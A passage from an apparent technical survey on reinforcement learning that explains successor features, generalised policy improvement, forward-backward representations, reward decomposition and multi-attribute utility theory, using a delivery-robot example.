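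In the second row, all three agents surprisingly kill fewer monsters when their objective counts only kills. The forecast covers just 32 steps, or less than four seconds, and an agent that ignores health and ammunition will often be dead or out of bullets soon after. The weights on health and ammunition therefore seem to serve as a proxy for kills beyond the forecast.

In Dosovitskiy and Koltun's most quoted result, an agent that predicted all three measurements (health, ammunition and kills) averaged 22.6 kills in mazes with varied wall textures, while one that predicted only kills averaged 10.3. They conclude that several measurements make a better training signal than a single reward. That may be right, but the comparison also changes the goal, because the agent that predicted only kills had no way to manage its health or ammunition.

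### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, combined Dayan's long-run totals with a weighted sum. They describe each step by a list of features, φ, such as parcels delivered and items damaged during that step. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The weights w specify everything the agent values. Barreto and colleagues compare them to an animal's preference for food or water, which changes as it gets hungry or thirsty, and to the prices of a factory's goods, which change while the production line stays the same.

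The successor features of a policy, written ψ, are the expected discounted totals of these features. They obey a Bellman equation with a vector in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of [φ + γψ(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The value of taking action a in state s, and following the policy afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

For a two-step example, suppose the robot delivers one parcel on its first step and damages nothing, so φ = (1, 0). On its second and last step it delivers two parcels and damages one item, so φ = (2, 1). With γ = 0.9, the successor features at the start are

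ψ = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (2, 1) = (2.8, 0.9)

With weights (1, −1), the value is 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9. Adding up the discounted rewards gives the same answer, since the first step earns 1, the second earns 2 − 1 = 1, and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If damage counts double, the robot reuses the vector and gets 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. The weights are the same at every step, so the robot can apply them once to the totals instead of to each step.

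Any method that learns values from rewards can also learn ψ, one feature at a time. The weights are easier to learn. If the owner doesn't state them, the robot can estimate them by ordinary regression from a few steps where it observes both the features and the reward. For example, if a step with one delivery and no damage has a reward of 1, the weight on deliveries is 1. If a step with one breakage and no delivery has a reward of −2, the weight on damage is −2.

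### The right value for an old policy

Without discounting, the pair (9, 5) is the successor feature vector of policy P. Suppose the robot has also learned a cautious policy, Q, under which it makes 3 deliveries and damages nothing. Under a third policy, R, it would make 8 deliveries and damage one item, but it has never learned R. Following R, the robot would spend the morning fetching a trolley from the basement and make all its deliveries in the afternoon.

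| Policy | Deliveries and damaged items | Value with weights (1, −1) | Value with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (learned) | (9, 5) | 4 | −1 |
| Q (learned) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| R (not learned) | (8, 1) | 7 | 6 |

When the owner doubles the weight on damage, the robot immediately calculates the correct new values of P and Q. It switches from P to Q and earns 3, which is better than staying parked. It could have earned 6 with R, but it can't discover the trolley option from the vectors (9, 5) and (3, 0). The robot can correctly revalue the policies it already has, but the best policy for the new weights may be one it has never considered. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the need for someone to choose the features in advance.

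### Generalised policy improvement

At every step, the robot can calculate w · ψ(s, a) for each action a, using the successor features of every stored policy, and take the action with the highest result. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They proved that it does at least as well as following any one stored policy for the whole shift, and often better.

Suppose the shift consists of two decisions, one for the morning and one for the afternoon. P delivers 6 parcels and damages 5 items in a morning round through a crowded lobby, then delivers 3 parcels safely in the afternoon. Q delivers 2 parcels in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, with no damage. With weights (1, −2), the robot compares its options for the morning by assuming that it will follow either P or Q afterwards:

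| Morning action | Value if P follows | Value if Q follows |
|---|---|---|
| P's round | −1 | −3 |
| Q's round | 5 | 3 |
| Fetch the trolley | 3 | 1 |

The best entry is 5, so the robot does Q's round in the morning. In the afternoon P's round is worth 3 and Q's is worth 1, so the robot switches to P. It ends the shift with 5 deliveries and no damage, which is better than it could do by following either stored policy alone.

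The combined policy still misses R, which is worth 6. Neither P nor Q would use the trolley even if the robot had one, so fetching it appears to waste the morning. The combined policy would use it, because once the robot had the trolley, it could see that the afternoon trolley round is worth 8 − 2 = 6. If the robot now learns successor features for the combined policy, fetching the trolley will score 6 and a second round of improvement will find R. But this requires more of the learning that the robot was trying to avoid.

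The guarantee follows from a short argument. Taking the best-looking action and then following the best stored policy is at least as good as following any stored policy from the start. Making the same choice again at the next step can only help, and so on. When the stored values may be wrong by up to ε, the value of the combined policy is at least

(value of the best stored policy) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

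With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the combined policy could be worse than the best stored one by at most 2.

A further result compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new weights. If each stored policy was optimal for its own old weights, the loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φmax × d + ε)

Here φmax is the greatest length the feature vector can have on any step, and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones. The agent should therefore do well if it has already solved a similar task. The result doesn't apply to the robot, because P was not optimal even for the old weights, under which R was worth 7.

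The bound is also loose. For a robot that can deliver at most one parcel and damage at most one item per step, φmax is about 1.4. If γ = 0.9 and the weights change from (1, −1) to (1, −2), then d = 1 and the bound allows a loss of about 28. But every policy for this robot is worth between −20 and 10 under the new weights, so the loss could never exceed 30. A change of 0.1 in the weight on damage gives a more useful limit of about 2.8.

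### Early experiments with stored policies

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, and the rewards for the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, the agents with successor features received more than twice as much reward per task as an agent that reused its old policies in a simpler way. That agent received about twice as much as one that learned by ordinary trial and error.

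They also trained a simulated arm to reach 4 of 12 targets. As it practised these, it improved at reaching the other 8. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the network was already learning to predict the distances that mattered for the untrained ones.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) moved to a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw only through a first-person camera. Four numbers defined each task, one reward for each kind of object. After training on a few base tasks, the agent performed well on new ones almost immediately, even when some objects carried penalties, which it had never encountered in training. Agents that learned each new task in full eventually matched or overtook it on some tasks. A version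 that started from the stored policies and then kept learning beat the others on almost all tasks.

In this experiment the features were the rewards of the base tasks, so each successor feature was an ordinary value function. That is harmless when the reward for hats counts hats, but if the base rewards were people's ratings, the agent would have the same problem as the robot that stored two ratings.

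The paper also explains that an agent needs a useful set of policies as well as good features. Suppose every base task penalises one kind of object. The rewards still cover every possible combination of weights, but the best policy for each task is to stand still. An agent that has stored only ways of standing still has little to combine when asked to collect hats. Barreto and colleagues left open how to choose a set of policies that works for all weights.

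### Learning a policy for every set of weights

One solution is to learn the policies in advance. In 2018 Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced universal successor features, which come from a single network that takes a set of weights, z, as an additional input. The network trains on many values of z and learns the successor features of a good policy for each. If the robot had trained this way, it could have found the trolley before its owner changed the weights.

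In the option keyboard, which Barreto and other colleagues introduced in 2019, the weights don't have to match what the owner wants overall. A higher-level learner chooses a set of weights, the agent acts on them for a while by generalised policy improvement, and then the learner chooses again. A delivery robot might use weights that favour caution near a glass display and speed in an empty corridor.

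Both methods need someone to supply the features, but forward-backward representations learn them along with the predictions. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, approximate the long-run visits in Dayan's table with two short vectors. The forward vector F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The backward vector B(s′) describes how the agent tends to reach state s′. Their product, F · B, estimates how often the agent will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data.

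When someone specifies a reward, the agent calculates

z = average over the training data of [reward in s × B(s)]

and takes whichever action has the highest F(s, a, z) · z. To reach a particular state, it simply uses that state's B as z. The agent does no planning and no further learning, which is why researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. If F and B matched the visits exactly, the resulting policy would be the best one for any reward at all. With vectors of limited length they can't, and the policy is exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the numbers in B.

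Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of choosing features for universal successor features. They tested these methods on 13 tasks with simulated bodies, using several sets of recorded movements without reward labels. With a good set of recordings, the forward-backward agent scored 85% as high as TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately on each task with that task's rewards. Features based on how states connect to one another also did well. Features from networks trained to reconstruct the state or predict the next one gave inconsistent results; a feature can be useful for describing a scene even if rewards are unlikely to depend on it.

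Successor features trained only to get the total z · ψ right may not correctly forecast the individual outcomes. The agent needs only this total to choose an action, so Touati and colleagues trained their successor features to predict it without requiring every entry of ψ to be correct, which improved performance. But with weights (1, −1), a network trained this way could store (4, 0) for policy P as easily as (9, 5), because both give 4. The entries would look like forecasts of deliveries and damage, but the total they give for the same policy could be wrong under any other weights. Touati and colleagues' forward-backward agent keeps the full training objective and adds a term that focuses on the total. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) trains F and B in a similar way.

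Later work has mostly made these agents larger and more robust. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses forward-backward representations to control a humanoid robot. It trains without rewards in a simulator, using recordings of human movement to keep the learned behaviour close to natural motion. The robot can then perform a requested movement or pursue a specified reward without retraining. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls such agents behavioural foundation models. It also discusses another of them, TD-JEPA, which uses temporal-difference learning to train an encoder similar to V-JEPA 2's, so that its embeddings predict long-run outcomes as well as the next image. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if z did not tie each policy to a reward, the agent might need a computationally demanding search through its policies for each new task.

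### One value for each part of the reward

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for falling. An agent can learn a separate value for each part and add these values up to choose its actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to find out why agents fail. A model of the brain called Reward Bases has a similar structure. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed using separate values to inspect and control an AI's motives.

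In a game where the agent lands a spacecraft, the predicted value of the landing bonus stayed flat at the end of each flight, although the bonus was getting closer. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations didn't change meanwhile, so it couldn't tell how long it had been waiting. MacGlashan and colleagues added the time since the craft had stopped moving to the observations, and the predictions improved markedly. The agent also sometimes predicted a positive total for crash penalties, which is impossible. Ruling out positive predictions for these penalties made the values easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned to land.

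A simulated two-legged walker had a more serious problem. Early in training it fell far more often than it moved forward, so the penalty for falling dominated its decisions and it learned to stand still. The researchers cut the weight on falling to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1 during training. The walker then made much more progress early on. They could adjust this weight freely because none of the predictions included it.

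To measure how much each part of the reward influenced a decision, they calculated how much the agent's preferred action would shift without that part. A part's influence can differ greatly from the size of its value. If the delivery robot makes 9 deliveries on every route, deliveries make up most of each route's value but don't influence which route it takes.

MacGlashan and colleagues started from SAC, a standard algorithm for actions such as motor forces. Their first version with separate values did significantly worse than the original across eight test environments. To avoid overestimating value, SAC trains two networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. Suppose one network predicts 9 from deliveries and −5 from damage, for a total of 4, and the other predicts 7 and −4, for a total of 3. Taking the lower estimate of each part gives 7 − 5 = 2, which is below both totals. The researchers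 fixed this by using all the predictions from whichever network had the lower total. They also changed the training so that learning one part would interfere less with learning the others. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed ordinary SAC overall, though its scores varied more.

Value decomposition does not always predict outcomes, because each value may still be a forecast of someone's judgment. Like successor features for a single policy, its values also describe only the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights shows what that policy would be worth under the new weights, but not what to expect after the agent retrains with them.

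### Rewards that the features cannot express

If the robot's owner starts to mind noise, no weights on deliveries and damage will produce the right reward. Barreto and colleagues extended their error bound to such cases in 2018 by adding a term equal to 2 / (1 − γ) times the gap between the true reward and the closest reward the features can express. This term uses the gap at the single worst step, so a rare event that the features miss, such as dropping a parcel on someone, can make the bound useless.

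In practice the damage can be mild. In one experiment, an agent was retrained on base tasks that couldn't distinguish the third kind of object from the fourth, then tested on tasks where the two had different rewards. Performance fell on some tasks, but the effect was generally small.

A reward can also depend on a measured attribute in a way that no fixed weight captures. For example, an owner might forgive one breakage a shift but not five. Such preferences require distributional or non-linear extensions. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the forward-backward approach in this direction.

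### Policies and data that do not carry over

Successor features depend on the policy even when the rewards are easy to express. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that kept adjusting a single set of successor features. The agent had to cross a grid of 100 squares to a goal that moved to another corner every 100 attempts. It took 34.5 steps on average, compared with 99.5 for an agent that learned ordinary values.

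This success depended on the agent exploring almost at random each time the goal moved. When the researchers instead kept 30% of actions random throughout, the agent learned to reach the first goal but failed to reach the others within the 200-step limit. Its predictions described a policy for reaching the old corner and were a poor starting point for the new one. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that an agent can start its search for a new policy from old successor features, but must then relearn them. They did not store several policies and combine them, so the failed run is not evidence against generalised policy improvement.

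Agents that learn from recordings have a related problem, because they can learn little about places and actions that the recordings leave out. If nobody recorded the trolley, the robot has no sound basis for predicting what it would do with one. The forward-backward formula, for example, calculates z by averaging over the training data, so a state missing from the data adds nothing to z. An owner could attach an enormous penalty to such a state without changing the robot's behaviour.

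Poor data can also distort the values of actions that appear in the recordings. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that biased value estimates can lead an agent to merely imitate the behaviour in its data instead of choosing better actions. The paper introduces more expressive networks for F and B, and includes tests with only 100,000 recorded steps from each dataset.

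Stored totals also go out of date when the world changes, as they did when someone waxed the floors. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) developed a version for tasks that differ in both their rewards and how actions lead to new states. Their bound on generalised policy improvement gets looser the more the new environment differs from the old one. They assume that rewards and transitions are both linear in known features, and they tested the method only on grids.

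A second robot in the building can have the same effect as a waxed floor. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the reuse of stored policies: the environment works as it did before, and only one agent is making decisions. If both robots switch to new policies when the owner changes the weights, each relies on stored totals that are based on the other following its old route. Both may then choose the quiet corridor because it used to be empty.

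## Multi-attribute utility functions and the predictions each one needs

Most of the evaluators described so far, including those that use successor features, multiply each attribute by a weight and add the results. This is simple and requires only forecasts of averages, but it can't represent everything an owner might want. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s, describes which preferences each combining rule can represent. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) was a draft of what became a popular textbook on the subject. The theory matters for agents because the combining rule determines what they have to predict.

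### Two plans with the same averages

Suppose the delivery robot has one load of parcels for the north office and another for the south office. Tonight it has to put each load in one of the building's two lifts. Tomorrow one of the lifts will be out of service, and the robot doesn't know which. If it puts both loads in one lift, either both will arrive or neither will. If it puts one load in each lift, exactly one will arrive.

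The two attributes, each running from 0 to 1, are x, the share of the north office's load that arrives, and y, the share of the south office's load that arrives. In decision theory, each plan is called a lottery. The one-lift plan gives even odds of (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the split plan gives even odds of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Under both plans, each office has a 50% chance of getting its whole load, and gets half of it on average. A robot that forecasts each office separately therefore can't tell the plans apart, however accurate its forecasts are.

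If the offices are unrelated customers, the owner may not care which plan the robot chooses. But if they are building two halves of one exhibit, one load is of little use without the other, so the owner should prefer the one-lift plan. If the loads are duplicate sets of equipment for a meeting that either office could host, the split plan is better because it guarantees that the meeting can go ahead.

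### Preferences between sure outcomes

An attribute is preferentially independent of the others if a person ranks its levels in the same order no matter what levels the other attributes are fixed at. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, give the example of an apartment. People typically prefer lower rent, more room and a better location, whatever the levels of the other two attributes. The size of a car may not be preferentially independent. Someone might prefer a large car to a small one if both have power steering, but prefer the small one if neither does, because a large car is harder to handle without it.

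The condition also applies to groups of attributes, and a group can fail even if each attribute passes by itself. Winterfeldt and Fischer found an example in their own preferences. They always preferred a farm to a city apartment and a 20-minute drive to work to an hour's drive. But they preferred a farm an hour from work to an apartment 20 minutes away only if there was a high-speed transit system nearby, and otherwise preferred the apartment.

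If there are at least three attributes and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, then under some technical conditions a sum of single-attribute functions ranks all sure outcomes correctly. However, the same sum may rank gambles wrongly. Suppose an owner's utility is the product xy. Its logarithm, log x + log y, is a sum that ranks sure outcomes in the same order. The owner can choose between a certain (0.5, 0.5) and even odds of (1, 1) or (0.1, 0.1). The certain outcome has a utility of 0.25 and the gamble has an average utility of 0.505, so the owner prefers the gamble. Under the sum of logarithms, the certain outcome scores about −1.4 and the gamble averages about −2.3, so the certain outcome ranks higher.

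Preferential independence also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications rely on preferential independence to justify adding up values without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference.

### Preferences between gambles

Utility independence is a stronger condition. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences between gambles on that attribute don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, a commuter might choose between a train that always takes 40 minutes and a bus that takes either 30 or 60. That choice probably doesn't depend on the commuter's rent.

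Winterfeldt and Fischer describe a case where the condition fails. Someone can accept $15 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning $100 and losing $50. They may gamble if they are also getting a colour television, since it would make up for a loss, but take the $15 if they aren't. They prefer more money to less in both cases, so money is still preferentially independent of the television.

Additive independence is an even stronger condition. Attributes are additively independent if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, and not on which levels occur together. This probably holds for someone who might win a book token in one raffle and a pot plant in another, since they are unlikely to mind whether the two wins tend to come together.

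It fails for many people when the prizes are a car and some money. In another of Winterfeldt and Fischer's examples, one gamble gives even odds of either a new Porsche plus $4,000 or a 12-year-old Volkswagen and no money. The other gives even odds of either the Porsche and no money or the Volkswagen plus $4,000. Both gambles offer the same chance of each car and each sum, but Winterfeldt and Fischer expect most people to choose the second because it gives a fairly good result either way.

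Attributes can be utility independent without being additively independent. In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013) consider a person who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. This person always prefers a better chance of health, whatever their wealth, and a better chance of wealth, whatever their health. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the only possibilities are both or neither, with even odds, it rises to 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are each still one half.

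All these conditions describe what a person wants, while probabilistic independence means that knowing the level of one attribute doesn't change the probabilities for another. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the history of another condition with a similar name, which concerns decisions under risk and doesn't require several attributes.

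### The additive form

To write down the combining rules, let U be 0 when every attribute is at its worst level and 1 when every attribute is at its best. Each attribute also has its own utility function, uᵢ, which runs from 0 to 1. Its weight, kᵢ, is the utility of an outcome with that attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. The additive form is

U = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

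and the weights add up to 1.

Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, reports that a person's utility has this form if and only if the attributes are additively independent. Fishburn and Robert Pollak had each derived the form separately in the 1960s. For two attributes the proof takes only a few lines. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, defines independence using pairs of 50–50 gambles like the robot's two plans. Suppose an owner is always indifferent between even odds of (x, y) or (0, 0) and even odds of (x, 0) or (0, y). As in Ramsey's method, the equal probabilities cancel, and

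U(x, y) + U(0, 0) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y)

Since U(0, 0) is 0, the utility of any outcome is a function of x alone plus a function of y alone.

### The multiplicative form

If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, their utilities may also interact, but only in one way. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derives the rule. If y is utility independent of x, changing x can shift or stretch the utility curve for y but can't otherwise change its shape. So there is a positive function f for which

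U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + f(x) × U(0, y)

The same argument with the attributes exchanged gives

U(x, y) = U(0, y) + g(y) × U(x, 0)

Setting these equal and rearranging gives

[f(x) − 1] / U(x, 0) = [g(y) − 1] / U(0, y)

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both must equal some constant, K. Therefore f(x) = 1 + K × U(x, 0), and

U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y) + K × U(x, 0) × U(0, y)

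With more attributes, this form requires every group of attributes to be utility independent of the rest. The general rule is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

At the best outcome, U and every uᵢ equal 1, so K has to satisfy

1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ)

If the weights add up to less than 1, K is positive and the attributes are worth more together than separately. If they add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0, and each attribute partly substitutes for the others. If they add up to exactly 1, K is 0 and the utility is additive. For two attributes the solution is

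K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂)

Suppose the owner of the exhibit gives each office a weight of 0.3, because one load by itself is worth little. Then K = 0.4 / 0.09, or about 4.44. The owner with duplicate equipment gives each office a weight of 0.7, so K = −0.4 / 0.49, or about −0.82. If the utility of each load rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, the two plans have these expected utilities:

| Use of the loads | Utility | Both loads in one lift | One load in each lift |
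|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated customers | 0.5x + 0.5y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two halves of one exhibit | 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4xy | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Duplicate equipment | 0.7x + 0.7y − 0.4xy | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The one-lift plan always scores 0.5 because it gives even odds of the best and worst outcomes. The split plan is certain to deliver one load, so its score is the utility of one load.

Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, made the form easier to check by showing that n assumptions are enough to establish that a utility function over n attributes is either multiplicative or additive. Each assumption involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on a single attribute, so people should be able to judge whether it fits their own preferences.

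The multiplicative form can reverse a preference outside the range of outcomes its designer considered. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, show that if utility has no upper or lower limit, it must either be additive or reverse a person's preferences over some attribute. In the exhibit example, the benefit of sending more to the south office is 0.3 + 0.4x per unit of y. If the robot could also lose parcels already in the north office, x could fall to −1. The benefit would then be −0.1, and the robot would have a reason to withhold parcels from the south office.

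### The multilinear form

The multilinear form requires only that each attribute is utility independent of the rest. For three attributes it is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃

The multilinear form has a separate constant for every combination of attributes, whereas in the multiplicative form K and the weights determine all the interactions. With two attributes, the two forms are the same.

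The difference appears if the robot also serves an unrelated customer in the east office, who receives a share z of a third load. The owner's utility might be

U = 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.3z + 0.3xy

The north and south loads interact, but neither interacts with the east load. The multiplicative form can't represent this, because its single K makes either every pair of attributes interact or none. Without the south load, the owner would rather supply the east office, worth 0.3, than the north office, worth 0.2. Once the south load has arrived, the north load is worth 0.5 and the preference reverses, much as the preference in Winterfeldt and Fischer's example did when the transit system was lost.

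This flexibility requires many more constants. With six attributes, the additive and multiplicative forms have six weights, while the multilinear form has 63 constants.

### What the agent has to predict

To calculate an expected utility, an agent averages U over the possible outcomes. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for an additive utility with two attributes

E[U] = k₁E[u₁(x₁)] + k₂E[u₂(x₂)]

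where E means the average over outcomes. The agent can forecast each attribute separately and ignore how the attributes vary together. If each uᵢ is also a straight line, the average level of each attribute is enough, which is why the robot could manage with the pair (9, 5).

Averages are not enough if a single-attribute utility is curved. Suppose an owner assigns a utility of 1 to a shift with no breakages, 0.95 to a shift with one and 0 to a shift with five. Under one policy, the robot breaks one item every shift. Under another, it breaks five items in one shift out of five and none in the others. Both policies average one breakage a shift, but the first has an expected utility of 0.95 and the second 0.8. The robot therefore needs the distribution of breakages, meaning the probability of each possible number. It still doesn't need to know whether breakages coincide with late deliveries.

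The expected value of a multiplicative utility has an additional term, Kk₁k₂E[u₁u₂]. Separate forecasts of the two attributes don't determine the average of u₁u₂. For the exhibit, the average of xy is 0.5 under the one-lift plan and 0 under the split plan. Keeney's formula for expected utility therefore uses the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of levels.

If the attributes are probabilistically independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so separate forecasts are again enough. For example, if each lift had an independent 50% chance of failing, splitting the loads would give an average xy of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the plan would score 0.4 for the exhibit and 0.6 for the duplicate equipment. Keeney shows that an agent can also replace the gamble on each attribute with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the owner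 considers just as good, and calculate the utility of those amounts.

Probabilistic independence has to hold under every plan the agent compares. This is a demanding condition because attributes often have common causes. For example, a robot that hurries may deliver more parcels and also break more, and a broken lift can delay every delivery at once. In the lift example, the plans differ only in how the two arrivals are related.

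What the agent has to predict also depends on which of its owner's values may change. The table distinguishes changes in the weights from changes in the shape of the single-attribute utilities.

| Combining rule | Prediction needed if only the weights may change | Prediction needed if the single-attribute utilities may also change |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, with straight-line utilities | The average of each attribute | The separate distribution of each attribute |
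| Additive, with curved utilities | The average utility of each attribute | The separate distribution of each attribute |
| Multiplicative or multilinear | The average utility of each attribute, and the average of each product of these utilities in the formula | The joint distribution of all the attributes |
| Multiplicative or multilinear, with probabilistically independent attributes | The average utility of each attribute | The separate distribution of each attribute |
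| A sum over groups of attributes | The average utility of each group | The joint distribution within each group |
| Any other rule | Usually the joint distribution of all the attributes | The joint distribution of all the attributes |

The sum over groups is a useful compromise, and an attribute may belong to more than one group. Suppose speed and quiet both matter more when people are in the building, but don't otherwise interact. The utility is then a function of speed and occupancy plus a function of quiet and occupancy. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence, because speed and quiet are additively independent once occupancy is fixed. The robot needs the joint distribution of speed and occupancy and the joint distribution of quiet and occupancy, but not the joint distribution of all three. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016)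 credits Fishburn with introducing a general version of this form in 1967.

If each attribute has ten possible levels, the joint distribution of speed, quiet and occupancy has 1,000 entries, while the two distributions over pairs of attributes have 100 each. For six attributes, a full joint distribution has a million entries, while a separate distribution for each attribute requires only 60 in total.

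### Which predictors can supply it

Successor features provide only the average of each total, and Horde's demons each predict a single signal. Neither could distinguish the two lift plans without a feature or signal for the combination. A world model that simulates whole outcomes could distinguish them without listing a million probabilities. The robot would simulate each plan many times, record both shares each time, calculate the utility of each pair and average the utilities.

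The robot has to compute the utility of each pair before averaging, because averaging the pairs first would give (0.5, 0.5) for both plans. For the exhibit, that pair has a utility of 0.4, but the correct expected utility is 0.5 for the one-lift plan and 0.3 for the split plan. Hayes, Reymond and Roijers (2021), in *Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search*, make the same argument about agents whose users care about the result of a single run. Their planner learns a distribution over the utility of possible returns instead of relying on the average return. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that an agent with such a user must be able to sample from the distribution of returns.

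Researchers who train agents with several rewards often write the return as a random vector, a list of totals that varies from one run to the next. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes this vector's full distribution from each total's own distribution and from the list of averages. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines an agent's return as a random vector and its value function as the average of that vector. But many methods assume a weighted sum of the rewards. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is easy to implement because it turns the problem into one with a single reward, but it may not produce the behaviour people intended.

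The simpler, additive rule is often a reasonable approximation. Winterfeldt and Fischer report that additive models approximate other models rather well when more of each attribute is always better, or always worse. In the exhibit example, the additive rule 0.5x + 0.5y correctly ranks both loads above one and one above none, but it overvalues a single load by 0.2. This error has no effect if every plan delivers the loads together, but when the robot has to choose between the lifts, the rule wrongly treats the two plans as equal.

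### Linear rewards as additive utilities

The linear reward used with successor features is a special case of an additive utility. Like any additive utility, it rules out interactions between the totals. It also makes utility linear in each total, so the tenth delivery is worth as much as the first, and an even chance of 18 deliveries or none is as good as nine for certain. Other additive utilities can be nonlinear in each attribute, like the one for an owner who forgives a single breakage.

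Linear utility functions also fix the rate at which one attribute can make up for another. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives wealth and the air we breathe as an example where a fixed rate is clearly wrong. The amount of money that would compensate someone for losing some air depends on how much air they have left.

A designer can remove some of these restrictions by redefining the features. For the forgiving owner, the designer could replace the count of breakages with separate features for the first breakage of the shift, the second, and so on. Giving the first a small penalty and the rest larger ones reproduces the curve exactly, and the reward is still a weighted sum.

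A designer can also turn an interaction into a feature. The owner of the exhibit has the utility 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4xy. If the designer adds a third feature equal to xy, this becomes a weighted sum with weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The predictor then has to forecast the average of xy, which is 0.5 under the one-lift plan and 0 under the split plan. The robot still needs information about how the loads arrive together, but now stores it as the average of a feature. It can switch to the duplicate-equipment utility by changing the weights to (0.7, 0.7, −0.4).

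Using products of attributes as features makes the list of features longer. Six attributes have 15 pairs and 63 possible products, counting the single attributes. With enough features, any utility function over a finite set of outcomes becomes linear, because the designer can create one feature for each outcome and use the outcome's utility as its weight. For six attributes with ten levels each, the owner would then have to supply a million weights, and dividing outcomes into attributes would no longer save any work.

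The designer still has to choose the features in advance. If the robot learned only the averages of x and y, and the previously unrelated customers start to collaborate on an exhibit, it can't work out the average of xy from those averages. It has to collect new data or go back to records of complete outcomes.

Sometimes a better choice of attributes removes the interaction without adding features. Abbas describes how Keeney reformulated decision problems so that preferences for one attribute depended less on the others. In the exhibit example, the designer might replace the two offices' deliveries with the number of exhibits completed. Abbas also recommends separating what people value directly from what only contributes to it. A house buyer who cares about total cost should not count maintenance again as a separate attribute, unless the buyer also takes pride in low maintenance.

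But a shorter list of attributes can leave out something the owner values. Fishburn warns that describing options by their attributes assumes any two options with the same description are equally good. A robot that counts only completed exhibits would treat a morning when one load arrived the same as a morning when neither did, even if the north office could have used its parcels for something else.

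Redefined features can also require the agent to remember more. If the north load arrives in the morning and the south load in the afternoon, neither delivery by itself shows that both offices have what they need. The robot's state has to include what it delivered earlier in the day so that the reward for the combination is correct.

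## Non-linear trade-offs over time

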